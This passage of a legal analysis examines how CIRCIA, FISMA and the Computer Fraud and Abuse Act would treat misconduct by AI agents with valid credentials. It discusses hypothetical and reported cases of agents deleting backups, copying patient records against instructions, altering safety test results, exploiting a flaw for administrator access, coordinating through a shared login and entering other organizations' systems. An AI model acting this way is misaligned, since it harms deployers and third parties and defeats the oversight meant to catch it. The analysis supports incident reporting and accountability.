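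The alternative is to treat the person or organization using the agent as the entity. If a contractor runs the agent for the hospital, the contractor is the entity, and the case closely resembles CISA's misconfiguration example. If the hospital runs the agent itself, the wording fits less well, because the hospital would be both the owner that makes the request and the entity that responds to it, and a request normally passes between two parties. If the hospital asked an employee to free up storage space and she used an agent to do it, she could be the entity, since CISA counts any person as one. This is probably the most natural way to apply the wording, but it makes the outcome depend on staffing arrangements that have little to do with the harm.

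Looking behind the agent also answers the question of good faith, which then depends on whether the contractor or employee acted honestly, so nobody has to decide whether software can. But this creates a difficulty when an agent deliberately goes against its instructions. A contractor may be honest and careful while its agent copies patient records to a place where the hospital has forbidden it to put them. If good faith were the only condition, the exclusion would cover this too.

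The "specific request" requirement prevents that result. The hospital asked for the records to stay on its own systems, so the agent did not copy them in response to a request. An honest error during an assigned task would therefore probably be excluded, while a deviation from instructions would probably be reportable. The distinction depends on the scope of the request, not the agent's motives, and the hospital can check that scope in its own prompts and contracts.

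Some cases would remain difficult. Suppose an agent told to free up storage switches off the backup service because it keeps filling the disk. This does free up storage, and nobody prohibited it. CISA's contractor was acting "within the parameters of a contract", so the hospital would have to decide whether disabling the backups was within the parameters of the task. A vague task makes it easier to argue that it was, which would give careless deployers the widest exclusion. But a standing order to "keep the servers running well" may not be a specific request at all. CISA doesn't seem very strict about how specific a request must be, because it would accept a published program that invites outside researchers to look for flaws.

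CISA insists that the authorization come before the conduct, so a system owner could not avoid a report by approving an agent's actions after discovering the damage.

The agency also says that a company that shuts down part of its network to stop ransomware must report the disruption, even though it caused the outage itself, because the original incident was not in good faith. The same reasoning would apply if a hospital took its records system offline to stop an agent that was sending patient data elsewhere. The transfer might have been too small to report on its own, but the shutdown could disrupt the hospital's services enough to meet the threshold.

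### When the owner doesn't know the cause

An organization often sees the damage before it knows who or what caused it. CISA does not want organizations to wait until they have confirmed the cause, so an organization must report if the harm meets one of the thresholds and it reasonably believes the harm "may have been perpetrated without lawful authority". If it knows the cause with certainty, it must report only if authority was in fact lacking.

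Suppose the hospital's staff arrive one morning to find the backups gone and an administrator account in the logs. A thief could have stolen the account, or the AI agent could have used it, either on its own or because an outsider manipulated it through prompt injection. The staff could reasonably believe that any of these had happened, and until they can rule out theft and prompt injection, they have good reason to report. If they learn on the fifth day that the agent had made a mistake, they can add this in a supplemental report.

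By contrast, a hospital that can show from its records within an hour that the agent misunderstood its task may conclude that the good-faith exclusion applies. CISA would then hear about the mistaken deletion only from the hospital with poor logs. That result is defensible if the purpose is to catch attacks early, but it would distort CISA's picture of how often agents make mistakes.

The rule on uncertainty covers doubts about facts. It helps less when the hospital knows what the agent did but not whether the agent legally lacked authority to do it. CISA advises organizations that are unsure whether an incident meets a threshold to report it anyway or contact the agency. A cautious lawyer would probably extend that advice to doubts about authority, particularly because CISA can subpoena a covered entity that fails to report.

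### Which organizations would report

Under the proposal, a covered entity must belong to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors and either exceed the federal small-business size standard for its industry or meet a sector-specific criterion. A hospital with 100 or more beds would be covered whatever its size as a business. So would a "critical access hospital", a category defined in federal health law.

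Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and CISA believes that the overwhelming majority of organizations belong to at least one sector, so a large AI developer would probably be covered by size alone. A small one would be covered if it knowingly provides software or IT services to the federal government, or if it sells or licenses software that is designed to run with elevated privileges or has direct or privileged access to computing resources. A company that sells agents to operate its customers' computers arguably meets the access test. A small research laboratory with no product and no government customers might not be covered at all.

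A covered developer does not have to report everything its agents do, because the duty belongs to the organization that experiences the incident. CISA explains that a service provider would not have to report harm to its customers just because the harm began with a compromise of its service. The provider reports only if it is itself a covered entity and suffers a substantial incident of its own. Harm to customers could cause such an incident if it were so widespread that it disrupted the provider's business.

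### The four test events

| Test event | Access reading | Harm reading | Most likely impact | Good-faith exclusion | Probable duty under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | No cyber incident | Cyber incident | Resiliency; perhaps integrity | Probably applies | None once the hospital knows the cause |
| Forbidden copy | No cyber incident | Cyber incident | Confidentiality | Does not apply | Hospital reports if the loss is substantial |
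| Misuse inside the developer | No cyber incident | Cyber incident | Integrity or confidentiality | Does not apply | Developer reports if it is covered and the loss is substantial |
| Third-party entry | Cyber incident | Cyber incident | Depends on what the agent does inside | Does not apply | System owner reports if it is covered and the loss is substantial |

The mistaken deletion fits the second impact better than the third, because services continue for now. CISA relies on a definition of resilience that includes the ability to "recover rapidly from disruption", and a hospital without backups has lost much of that ability. The impact on resiliency has already happened, even though any harm to patients is still to come. The rule refers to safety *and* resiliency, so a strict reader might require an impact on both. Losing the means to restore patient records also makes a hospital less safe,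 and CISA's example of a raised risk of a chemical release shows that an accident need not happen first.

The deletion could also be a substantial loss of integrity, depending on how much the agent destroyed. On the harm reading, the event therefore has a good chance of being a substantial cyber incident. It is excluded because the agent was honestly but mistakenly carrying out a specific request. Someone who refuses to look behind the agent for a human entity would not exclude it.

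The choice between the two readings matters most for the forbidden copy. Under the access reading, the transfer was lawful because the agent's credentials reached the outside storage service. Under the harm reading, the hospital's written instruction shows that nobody authorized the risk to its patients' privacy. The facts are close to CISA's example of unauthorized downloading to an online storage account. CISA describes that exfiltration as intentional, which may cause some argument because it is unclear whether an agent intends anything, but intent appears only in the example, not in the proposed definition.

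The remaining question is scale, for which CISA considers the volume and sensitivity of the data and the number of people affected. It would probably find that thousands of medical records qualify but a single appointment letter doesn't.

**Misuse inside the developer.** An agent that alters safety test results has damaged the integrity of the developer's information. Harm to research systems can qualify even though they provide no essential service to the public, because CISA chose to include systems that an organization might not consider critical. It is harder to show that the loss is substantial. A changed test result may involve only a few bytes but could mislead the company about whether a model is safe to release. CISA's factors include the "impact" of a loss as well as its volume, so the developer could consider that effect, but none of the agency's examples is similar.

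Copying model weights is easier to fit within the definition if the weights leave the company, since that would be exfiltration of highly valuable data. If the agent only moves them to another internal server, the developer would have to show that its access restrictions covered that server.

In 2026, agents at OpenAI used a shared login to leave notes for one another. This went beyond the login's purpose, but it would be difficult to identify a substantial loss. Later, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. CISA says that even brief access to privileged credentials, or to a server that controls who can log in to a network, could be a substantial loss of confidentiality. If the rule had been in force, OpenAI would have had to consider seriously whether the cluster access met that standard. It also could not have relied on the credentials being valid, because the agents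 had by then broken through technical limits.

Both readings give the same answer for the third-party entry, because the system's owner never gave the agent any authority. If the owner is a covered entity and suffers a substantial impact, it must report the incident.

The good-faith exclusion should not extend to the damage at Hugging Face, though a developer might try to use it on the owner's behalf. CISA's penetration test example covers harm to other organizations if the owner of the tested system requested the test. OpenAI had asked its agents to attack assigned software, and one could describe the damage as an unintended consequence of that test. But CISA's example concerns customers who lose a service because the provider's own system has gone down. Hugging Face was a separate organization and had requested nothing.

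The developer would generally have no duty to report the entry, since it experienced no incident in the other organization's system, even if it had the best evidence of what happened. This leaves a significant gap when the victim has noticed nothing, as with two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered, because the 72-hour reporting period starts only once the victim reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

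The fourth impact may sometimes apply, as with the malicious package that Mythos 5 published. A supply chain compromise is an incident in a system's supply chain that an adversary "can leverage, or does leverage", so it is enough that a hostile person could have exploited the package, whether or not the AI was itself an adversary. Any covered entity among the victims would then have had to report the resulting unauthorized access without showing that its loss was substantial. CISA cites a definition of unauthorized access that refers to an "individual" who gets in without permission, but the agency probably did not mean to exempt software.

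### What the final rule could change

CISA missed a statutory deadline of October 2025 and then aimed for September 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed the delays partly to a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security. The agency sent the final rule to the White House on October 1. MeriTalk reported in November that the final provisions and effective date were still unknown, so it is not yet clear whether the definitions have changed. National Law Review (2026), which expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, nevertheless presents the definitions from the 2024 proposal as those of the "Final Rule".

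Only Congress can change the phrase "without lawful authority", the requirement of actual jeopardy and the good-faith exclusion, because they come from the statute. CISA can decide how to explain them, how high to set the threshold and which organizations to cover, and industry has pressed it on those points. Commenters complained that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of low-impact events, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

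CISA heard similar objections at online town hall meetings in June 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many participants wanted the agency to drop the size criterion for covered entities. An AI developer's duties would then depend on sector-specific criteria, such as whether it sells to the government. Participants also argued that the incident definition would lead to overreporting. CISA asked for specific wording and objective criteria but promised no changes. Fein and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, think the requirements are unlikely to change substantially. They report no discussion of the authority element.

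A higher threshold would make little difference when an agent exposes a hospital's entire patient database, but it could easily exclude the altered safety results, where the harm is difficult to measure. CISA could provide more clarity by adding an example in which software with valid credentials causes the damage and explaining who counts as the "entity" in that case.

In the meantime, organizations outside the federal government can report voluntarily. CISA's more detailed form, introduced on November 9, 2026, asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. If a hospital's AI agent copied patient records, "insider threat" would be the closest of the four.

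## FISMA: a breach of policy is enough

The US government applies a broader definition of an incident to its own computers than CIRCIA applies to critical infrastructure. Under FISMA, an AI agent can cause an incident by breaking a written security rule, even if its credentials allowed the act and no damage resulted. Federal officials can therefore often avoid arguing about whether the agent had "lawful authority".

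Congress wrote FISMA to provide a comprehensive framework for protecting the information resources that support federal operations, according to the U.S. Code's *Purposes* section. Each agency head must protect the agency's information and systems, including those that a contractor or another organization handles on the agency's behalf. The Act covers a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and a company's server that stores patient records for the VA, but not a private hospital's own records.

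The definition also applies to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work, but most civilian oversight powers do not. Agencies report incidents on those systems to an office the President designates.

### The jeopardy limb and the policy limb

Section 3552(b)(2) of title 44 defines an incident as an occurrence that meets either of two conditions. The first is that it actually or imminently jeopardizes, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. CIRCIA also uses the phrase "without lawful authority", so the same dispute arises over whether the access or the harm must lack authority.

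FISMA's jeopardy limb nevertheless covers more than CIRCIA does. It includes imminent jeopardy, so it could cover the command OpenAI's model used to try to stop every process it could, even though the command timed out. It also has no exclusion for good-faith work at the system owner's request, so on the harm reading, an AI agent's honest mistake still counts as an incident.

Under the policy limb, an incident doesn't have to jeopardize information or a system. The limb covers a violation, or an "imminent threat of violation", of the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies (an organization's rules for using its computers). Suppose an agency prohibits storing its files on outside services, and an AI agent saves a published press release to one. The agent's credentials allowed it to use the service and the copy harms nobody, but saving the file there is still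 an incident because it violated the agency's rule.

The word "imminent" could matter more for AI agents than for people, because many agents produce written reasoning before they act, while employees rarely write down a plan to break a rule. If a monitoring tool detects that an agent is about to copy patient files and stops it, the agency has evidence of an imminent violation even though no file was copied.

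The policy limb does not itself require that the act be unauthorized, but the rule in question may. If a policy prohibits "unauthorized disclosure", the agency still has to decide whether the disclosure was unauthorized. The same is true of an alleged violation of a computer-crime statute. A rule with concrete terms, such as a list of approved storage services, avoids the problem.

A court would probably require a violation of "law" to have some connection to security, because the definition is in a subchapter on information security. Read literally, though, the word could cover any illegal act that involves a computer. US-CERT's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023), which CISA uses for federal reporting, are fairly broad on this point and include the example of a user who "performs illegal activities on a system".

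US-CERT's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2015) defined an incident only as a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of security policies, acceptable use policies or "standard security practices". "Standard security practices" could have covered conduct that any competent administrator would avoid, even if the agency had no rule against it. FISMA's "security procedures" more naturally means procedures that the agency has adopted, so the agency's written rules matter more under FISMA's policy limb.

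### Rules written for people

An agency's rules may never mention AI agents. Acceptable use policies usually address "users", and parts of FISMA imply that users are people. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section requires agencies to train "personnel, including contractors and other users" in their duty to follow security policies. The superseded *Federal Incident Reporting Guidelines* defined improper usage as a violation of those policies by "a person". An agency might conclude that software, like other equipment, cannot violate a policy addressed to users.

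The statute defines an incident as an occurrence and does not specify who or what must cause it, so this conclusion doesn't follow from the statute. Whether a policy was violated depends largely on how the agency wrote the rule. "Patient data must stay on approved systems" applies to the data, so a copy on an unapproved system violates it regardless of who or what made the copy.

A rule that "users must not send patient data to outside services" is harder to apply. The agency could treat the employee who started the agent as the user and the agent as her tool, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping agent. That reading makes sense if she told the agent to send the data. If she told it not to, she did what the rule required, and it would be strange to find her in breach because the software acted against her instructions.

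An agency can solve this by adding a sentence extending its rules to AI agents and other automated accounts. Many organizations may not have done so. SecureWorld, drawing largely on comments from security vendors, concluded that the idea of an "insider" had expanded to include AI agents faster than most governance programs had adapted.

### Whether a prompt is a security policy

If no rule covers the agent's conduct, the agency has to rely on the jeopardy limb and choose between its two readings. The agency could avoid that choice if an instruction in the agent's prompt counted as a policy and the agent had breached it.

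Suppose a VA employee tells an agent not to copy anything outside the hospital's network, and the agent does it anyway. If a VA policy already prohibits such copying, the agent has violated that policy, and the prompt is only useful evidence. If there is no such policy, the prompt probably doesn't count as one by itself. Agencies must base their security policies on risk assessments, and the chief information officer is responsible for developing and maintaining them, whereas the prompt is one employee's instruction with no risk assessment behind it.

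FISMA also lists "policies, procedures, and control techniques" as separate things an agency must maintain, but the policy limb mentions only policies and procedures. An instruction meant to keep an agent within limits could be a control technique, like a firewall setting. A broader reading would also make every ignored request a federal incident, such as "leave this spreadsheet alone until I've finished".

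System instructions that the agency's security office has written and approved are more likely to count as "security procedures". The Act requires security plans for particular systems or groups of systems. An agency could set an agent's limits in such a plan and copy them into the agent's system instructions.

The definition doesn't specify whose policies count, either. It makes more sense to use the agency's rules, because FISMA is about how agencies manage their own security. Read literally, though, the definition could also cover violations of other organizations' policies, such as the usage policies AI developers publish for their models or GitHub's terms of service, which some of the agents' activity violated in AISI's tests.

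### Federal rules that could cover agents

With a government-wide rule, agencies would not have to rely on prompts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' security programs, can set policy for them. The Commerce Department can issue mandatory standards developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, can issue compulsory security instructions called binding operational directives. An agent's violation of a rule from any of these sources would meet the policy limb.

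It is less clear whether any current rule limits what agents may do. The White House list of OMB memoranda through June 2026 includes memoranda on federal use of AI, buying AI and "unbiased AI principles", but none has AI agents in its title. This is only weak evidence that no such rule exists, since a general memorandum on AI could contain relevant requirements. The guidance on "control incidents" that three agencies published in October 2026 is voluntary, so an agent's departure from it is a violation only if the deploying agency has adopted the guidance as policy.

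CISA was preparing at least one directive on securing large language models in June 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026). Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the coming directives would focus on managing and fixing vulnerabilities. An agency could violate such a directive by leaving a known flaw unrepaired, but an AI agent's deletion of the wrong files might not violate it, because that mistake needn't involve a software flaw.

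### Notice to CISA

Agencies don't have to report everything that meets the definition. Under the current US-CERT guidelines, an agency must notify CISA of an incident that has "potentially compromised" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a federal civilian system, within one hour of its top-level security team or IT department identifying the incident. If the agency finds no effect on any of the three properties, reporting is voluntary. Mandatory reporting therefore still has a weak harm element, and the agency in the press release example could choose not to report.

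A cautious agency might report it anyway. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) states that FISMA requires agencies to notify and consult the federal incident center about "any" information security incidents.

The agency does not need to know the cause before it gives notice. US-CERT moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process, and the first notice focuses on effects. OMB also requires agencies to report any event they have investigated for 72 hours without determining its root cause or whether it was malicious, suspicious or benign. An AI agent's odd behavior under a valid account could easily remain unexplained that long.

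US-CERT's reporting categories include "Improper Usage", which covers violations of acceptable use policies by "an authorized user". An agency that doubts software can be a user can choose "Other". GovWin's *Federal Cybersecurity Incident Metrics Indicate Opportunities* (2024) reports that agencies attributed 12,261 of their 32,211 reported incidents in fiscal year 2023 to improper usage, more than to any other category. Most of those cases presumably involved people, but they show that agencies routinely treat rule-breaking by someone with valid access as an incident.

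OMB concluded from the 2023 figures that many agencies could detect policy violations but lacked automated means of preventing them, so users' technical permissions let them do things the rules prohibited. An AI agent with broad credentials could break a rule in the same way, much faster than a person could.

Such a broad definition brings in many trivial reports. Federal News Network reported that OMB considered 99% of all incidents in 2023 unsubstantiated or inconsequential. CISA could struggle to notice an early sign of serious misconduct by an agent among so many of them.

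### Major incidents

Congress left OMB to define a "major incident". An incident is major if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. A breach involving personal information is major if compromising that information is likely to cause the same kinds of harm. This general test doesn't depend on whether anyone acted without authority.

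OMB's numerical rule for major incidents depends on authority. An agency must declare a major incident if there is unauthorized modification, deletion or exfiltration of, or access to, the personal information of 100,000 or more people. OMB defines the first three as acts "without authorization or in excess of authorized access". The agency must therefore consider authority for the largest data breaches, even if it didn't do so when deciding whether there was an incident at all.

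An agent might use its own credentials to send 200,000 patient files to a forbidden storage service. The numerical rule applies if instructions and policies limit "authorized access", but it may not apply if the term means only technical permission. The wording resembles the CFAA's, which the Supreme Court narrowed in 2021, but OMB does not have to follow a criminal statute's meaning in a reporting rule. Including policies makes more sense here because FISMA already treats violating them as an incident. The general test would probably cover a leak of that size anyway.

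Once an incident is major, several deadlines apply:

- **One hour** to notify OMB and CISA, counted from the agency's decision that the incident is major.
- **Seven days** to notify the relevant committees of Congress and the agency's inspector general, counted from when it determines that it has a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident has occurred.
- **30 days** from discovering a major breach to send Congress a further report, which must estimate how many people the breach affected and the risk to them.

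OMB expects agencies to need some time to decide whether an incident is major, so a dispute about an AI agent's authority could delay notice. The agency makes that decision, although CISA will suggest the designation if it scores the incident as "High". OMB wrote these rules for fiscal year 2025, and no title on the White House list through June 2026 indicates newer annual guidance.

### How the definition reaches contractors

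FISMA places its duties on agencies, so a contractor has to check its contract to learn what it must report. Section 3004.470-2 of the Homeland Security Acquisition Regulation repeats both parts of FISMA's definition of an incident almost word for word. If a contractor's AI agent breaks an applicable security policy, the event can meet that definition even if the agent's credentials were valid.

Executive Order 14028 of 2021 also gives "cyber incident" the FISMA meaning. It states a policy that technology suppliers must promptly tell an agency when they discover a cyber incident involving a product or service they provide to it. The order directed officials to recommend contract terms for this reporting, including a limit of three days after detection for the most severe incidents.

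A contract like this could require an AI developer to report its agent's misconduct on an agency's computers. The developer would first have to discover the incident, though, and it might not see the agency's logs or know its internal rules. CIRCIA generally would not require a developer to report harm that only its customer suffered.

Contracts could also provide the missing rules for agents. In June 2026, the General Services Administration, a major federal purchasing agency, asked for comments on a draft clause about safeguarding data in AI, according to ExecutiveGov.

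### The four test events at a federal agency

For the two hospital events, suppose the VA runs the hospital. For misuse inside the developer, suppose a federal research agency trains its own AI model. For the entry into a third party's system, suppose a federal agency deploys the agent and a private company owns the system.

| Test event | Jeopardy limb | Policy limb | Must the agency notify CISA? |
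|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | Met on the harm reading | Met if the deletion breaks a backup procedure | Yes, if either limb is met |
| Forbidden copy | Met on the harm reading | Met if the instruction reflects a policy or procedure | Yes, if either limb is met |
| Misuse inside the developer | Met on the harm reading | Probably met | Yes, if either limb is met |
| Third-party entry | Met for the company's system | Probably met by the agency's own rules | Only if the entry may also have compromised a federal system |

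In the mistaken deletion, nobody had told the agent to leave the backups alone. But FISMA requires every agency to have "plans and procedures to ensure continuity of operations" for its systems, and if the VA's procedure requires a usable backup at all times, the deletion violates it. Notice is then due because the loss affects integrity and threatens availability. The incident would be major only if it was likely to harm public health or another listed interest. OMB's numerical rule fits poorly because the live records still exist and the agent had permission to delete files.

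The forbidden copy is an incident if the hospital's written instructions carry out a VA policy, even if it includes only one patient's file. The agency doesn't have to decide whether valid credentials amount to lawful authority. The number of patients matters later, when the agency decides whether the incident is major.

At the research agency, altering safety test results harms the integrity of federal information and almost certainly breaks a rule about official records. The policy part of the definition could also cover less serious conduct. If the agency's policy restricted a shared login to installing software, it would be an incident for agents to leave notes for one another through that login, as they did at OpenAI. If the notes had no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, the agency would not have to report the incident to anyone outside the agency.

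FISMA's policy test adds the most when the agent enters a third party's computer. The deploying agency has an incident if the agent broke the agency's acceptable use policy, even though the damage is on someone else's computer. The agency must then follow its internal response procedures. But the duty to notify CISA depends on harm to a federal system, and FISMA doesn't require the private victim to report. CISA might therefore hear of the entry only if the agency volunteers the information.

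### The same events at a private company

A private company with no federal systems or contracts has no duties under FISMA, and any reports it makes to US-CERT are voluntary. CIRCIA will cover some of these companies, but it doesn't treat a breach of policy as enough for an incident. In the forbidden copy, the broken instruction would therefore only be evidence that the agent lacked lawful authority. The mistaken deletion would probably be excluded as a good-faith error, and the deployer in the third-party entry would have no incident of its own to report.

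Counting policy breaches as incidents at private companies would close some of these gaps, but a company with strict written rules would then have more incidents than a careless company with no rules. Companies could also reduce their duties by deleting rules. Federal agencies have less room to do this because FISMA requires them to maintain security policies, and inspectors general or outside auditors evaluate their programs every year.

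A company with both government and private customers could face both definitions at once. If its agent copied VA patient records and a private hospital's records to the same forbidden service, a contract with FISMA's definition could treat the copying of the VA records as an incident from the first file. The company would have to analyze the copying of the hospital's records separately, starting with whether the agent had "lawful authority".

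## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act: access, damage and intent

A federal agency can record an AI agent's breach of a security policy as an incident without deciding who is to blame. A prosecutor using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has to name a defendant and prove what that defendant did and intended, which is difficult when an AI agent with valid credentials does something no person chose.

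The Act is section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Judge Milan Smith (2026) traced its expansion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit's opinion on Perplexity's shopping agent. The 1984 version protected only government computers and those holding national security or financial data. In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer", which includes any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, and so in practice almost any machine with an internet connection. Victims who lose less than $5,000 can still sue in some cases, for example if the violation impaired a patient's medical care.

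### Access: whether the gate was open

Section 1030(a)(2) punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. A thief with a stolen password acts without authorization. Under section 1030(e)(6), a person with authorized access exceeds it by using it to obtain or alter information they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

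For years, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the Act covered insiders who used valid access for their own ends. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), an employee who had decided to go into business for himself erased the data on his work laptop before returning it. The Seventh Circuit held that his disloyalty had ended his authority to use the laptop. In *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009), an employee had emailed company documents to himself and his wife. The Ninth Circuit rejected the *Citrin* approach and held that he kept his authority to use the computer until his employer revoked it, whatever he planned to do with the documents.

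The Supreme Court settled most of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database for about $5,000. The request was part of an FBI sting. He used his patrol-car computer and valid credentials, but his department allowed officers to use the database only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction 6–3.

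The case depended largely on the word "so". The government argued that Van Buren was not entitled "so" to obtain the record because he obtained it for a forbidden purpose. The majority read "so" as referring only to the means of obtaining it, a computer that the person is allowed to use. Van Buren could look up license plates on that computer with his login, so he had not exceeded his authorized access. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the ruling means that the offence covers people who enter off-limits files, folders or databases, but not people who obtain permitted information for an improper purpose.

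The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular part of it. They worried that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news or send personal email on a work computer against company policy.

For this offence, *Van Buren* therefore rules out the meaning of "authorized" that depends on the purpose of the access. The billing agent that listed local politicians' illnesses went beyond the purpose of its access, but the hospital had left the records open to it. A clerk with the same permissions who compiled the list by hand would not have exceeded authorized access.

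In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technological limits can close a gate or whether written limits in contracts and policies can too. An agent's deployer should therefore distinguish between two kinds of instruction. "Do not open psychiatric records" puts part of the system off limits, so a court could treat it as a gate even if the agent's credentials reach those records. "Do not send records outside the hospital" leaves every record open and restricts what the agent does with it afterwards. This second instruction looks much more like the police department's rule about the database, which did not help the government.

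Similarly, under the charging policy that the Justice Department announced in May 2022, federal prosecutors do not bring an "exceeds authorized access" case based on a contract or policy unless it entirely prohibits the defendant from accessing particular files or accounts.

The footnote hardly matters if an agent breaks through a technical limit. OpenAI's agents used a shared login to leave notes for one another, which went beyond the login's purpose but did not bypass a technical limit. Agents later did bypass one when they exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights. A person who did that on someone else's server would have a weak defense.

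### Damage that the owner did not permit

Section 1030(a)(5)(A) concerns authorization to cause damage and doesn't mention access. It applies to someone who knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command and, as a result, "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. A person who was authorized to log in can therefore still violate it.

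The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The definition doesn't mention confidentiality, and an agent that copies a file leaves the original intact and usable. *Van Buren* supports a narrow reading of damage as well. The majority observed that the Act's definitions of damage and loss concern technological harms, such as corrupted files, and fit poorly with the misuse of sensitive information.

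The leading case on an insider with full rights is *United States v. Thomas* (5th Cir. 2017). Michael Thomas managed IT at ClickMotive, a Texas software company. After the company fired his friend, he spent a weekend in December 2011 deleting more than 600 files, disabling backups and diverting executives' email. He also set up a change that would later stop employees from reaching the network remotely. His credentials allowed him to do all of this. He then left his resignation, with an offer to stay on as a consultant. The company spent more than $130,000 dealing with the damage.

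Thomas argued that damage was part of his job. Administrators routinely delete data and take systems offline, so he claimed that his employer, ClickMotive, had authorized him to impair its systems and that he could not have done it "without authorization". The Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction. It read the phrase as "without permission" and held that permission for some damage did not cover all damage. The court reasoned that routine deletions and planned outages benefit the network in the long run by freeing up storage and allowing maintenance, and that no reasonable employee could have believed ClickMotive permitted the sabotage.

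This reasoning about authority transfers well to an AI agent. It applies even without a technical barrier or a written rule, because a court can infer what an owner permits from the nature of the work. If a hospital's agent switches off the backup service because it keeps filling the disk, the agent's administrator rights do not prove that the hospital allowed this. The Fifth Circuit included stopping the backups among the acts that nobody at ClickMotive could have thought acceptable.

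The mistaken deletion is harder to classify, because the hospital asked for the kind of cleanup that the court considered normal. The hospital could argue that it permitted the agent to delete redundant copies but not its only means of recovery. A defendant could reply that anyone who orders a cleanup accepts some risk of error. A criminal court would rarely need to choose between these arguments, since nobody intended to damage the backups.

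Cases involving AI agents usually lack the element of intent. Thomas spent a weekend on sabotage and then resigned, which gave the jury ample reason to infer that he meant to do harm. The statute requires a similar finding about a human being when an agent sabotages a system against its deployer's wishes. *Thomas* helps to show that valid credentials are no defense, but in the agent's case there may be no person who meant to do harm and could be charged.

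The decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it predates *Van Buren*. A defendant could now argue that "authorization" throughout the Act should mean permission to access a computer. That argument is hard to win, because *Van Buren* interpreted a defined phrase about obtaining or altering information, and the damage provision is not about access.

### Who "accessed" Amazon

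The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity raised the question of to whom an AI agent's actions should be attributed. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the customer's computer. When a customer asks its agent, the Assistant, to find a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity also chose not to make the browser identify itself when the agent was active, although doing so would have let Amazon block the agent.

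In March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction after finding strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She had indicated at a hearing that the decision was close. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and heard the appeal in June.

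Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. It argued that the software had no intent of its own, so any intent belonged to the customer. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, which acted autonomously and did much more than display a page, so the Assistant's acts were Perplexity's.

On August 4 the panel vacated the injunction. It first ruled that the Assistant could not be the one accessing a computer. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Smith, citing a definition from the federal firearms chapter, read that word to mean a person, including a company. The CFAA's own definition of "person" ends with "legal or other entity", but that phrase follows a list of individuals, firms and institutions, so it offers little support for treating software as a defendant.

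Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers either, because its servers never communicated directly with them. As SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains, the panel held that customers entered Amazon's systems with the Assistant's help. Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. It feared that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to prosecution. Amazon's claim under California's computer access law failed for the same reason, even though that law defines access more broadly.

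The panel limited its holding to the meaning of "access" on the record before it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The panel left tort claims open and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's right to regulate its customers through terms of service. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the panel did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization. The earlier *Power Ventures* ruling, in which users' consent did not override Facebook's refusal, therefore still stands.

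The panel held only that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity itself accessed its computers. Some press accounts made the decision sound broader, describing points the panel did not decide. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* called it the first federal appellate ruling on whether agents acting for users "can legally access online platforms". Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, told retailers and publishers that no statute lets them bar agent traffic.

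Even if customers are the ones who access Amazon, they may not be authorized to do so with an agent that Amazon has prohibited. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, raised the possibility that Amazon could sue the customers. The panel thought it unlikely that Congress meant to make them criminals, but it was not ruling on a case against a customer.

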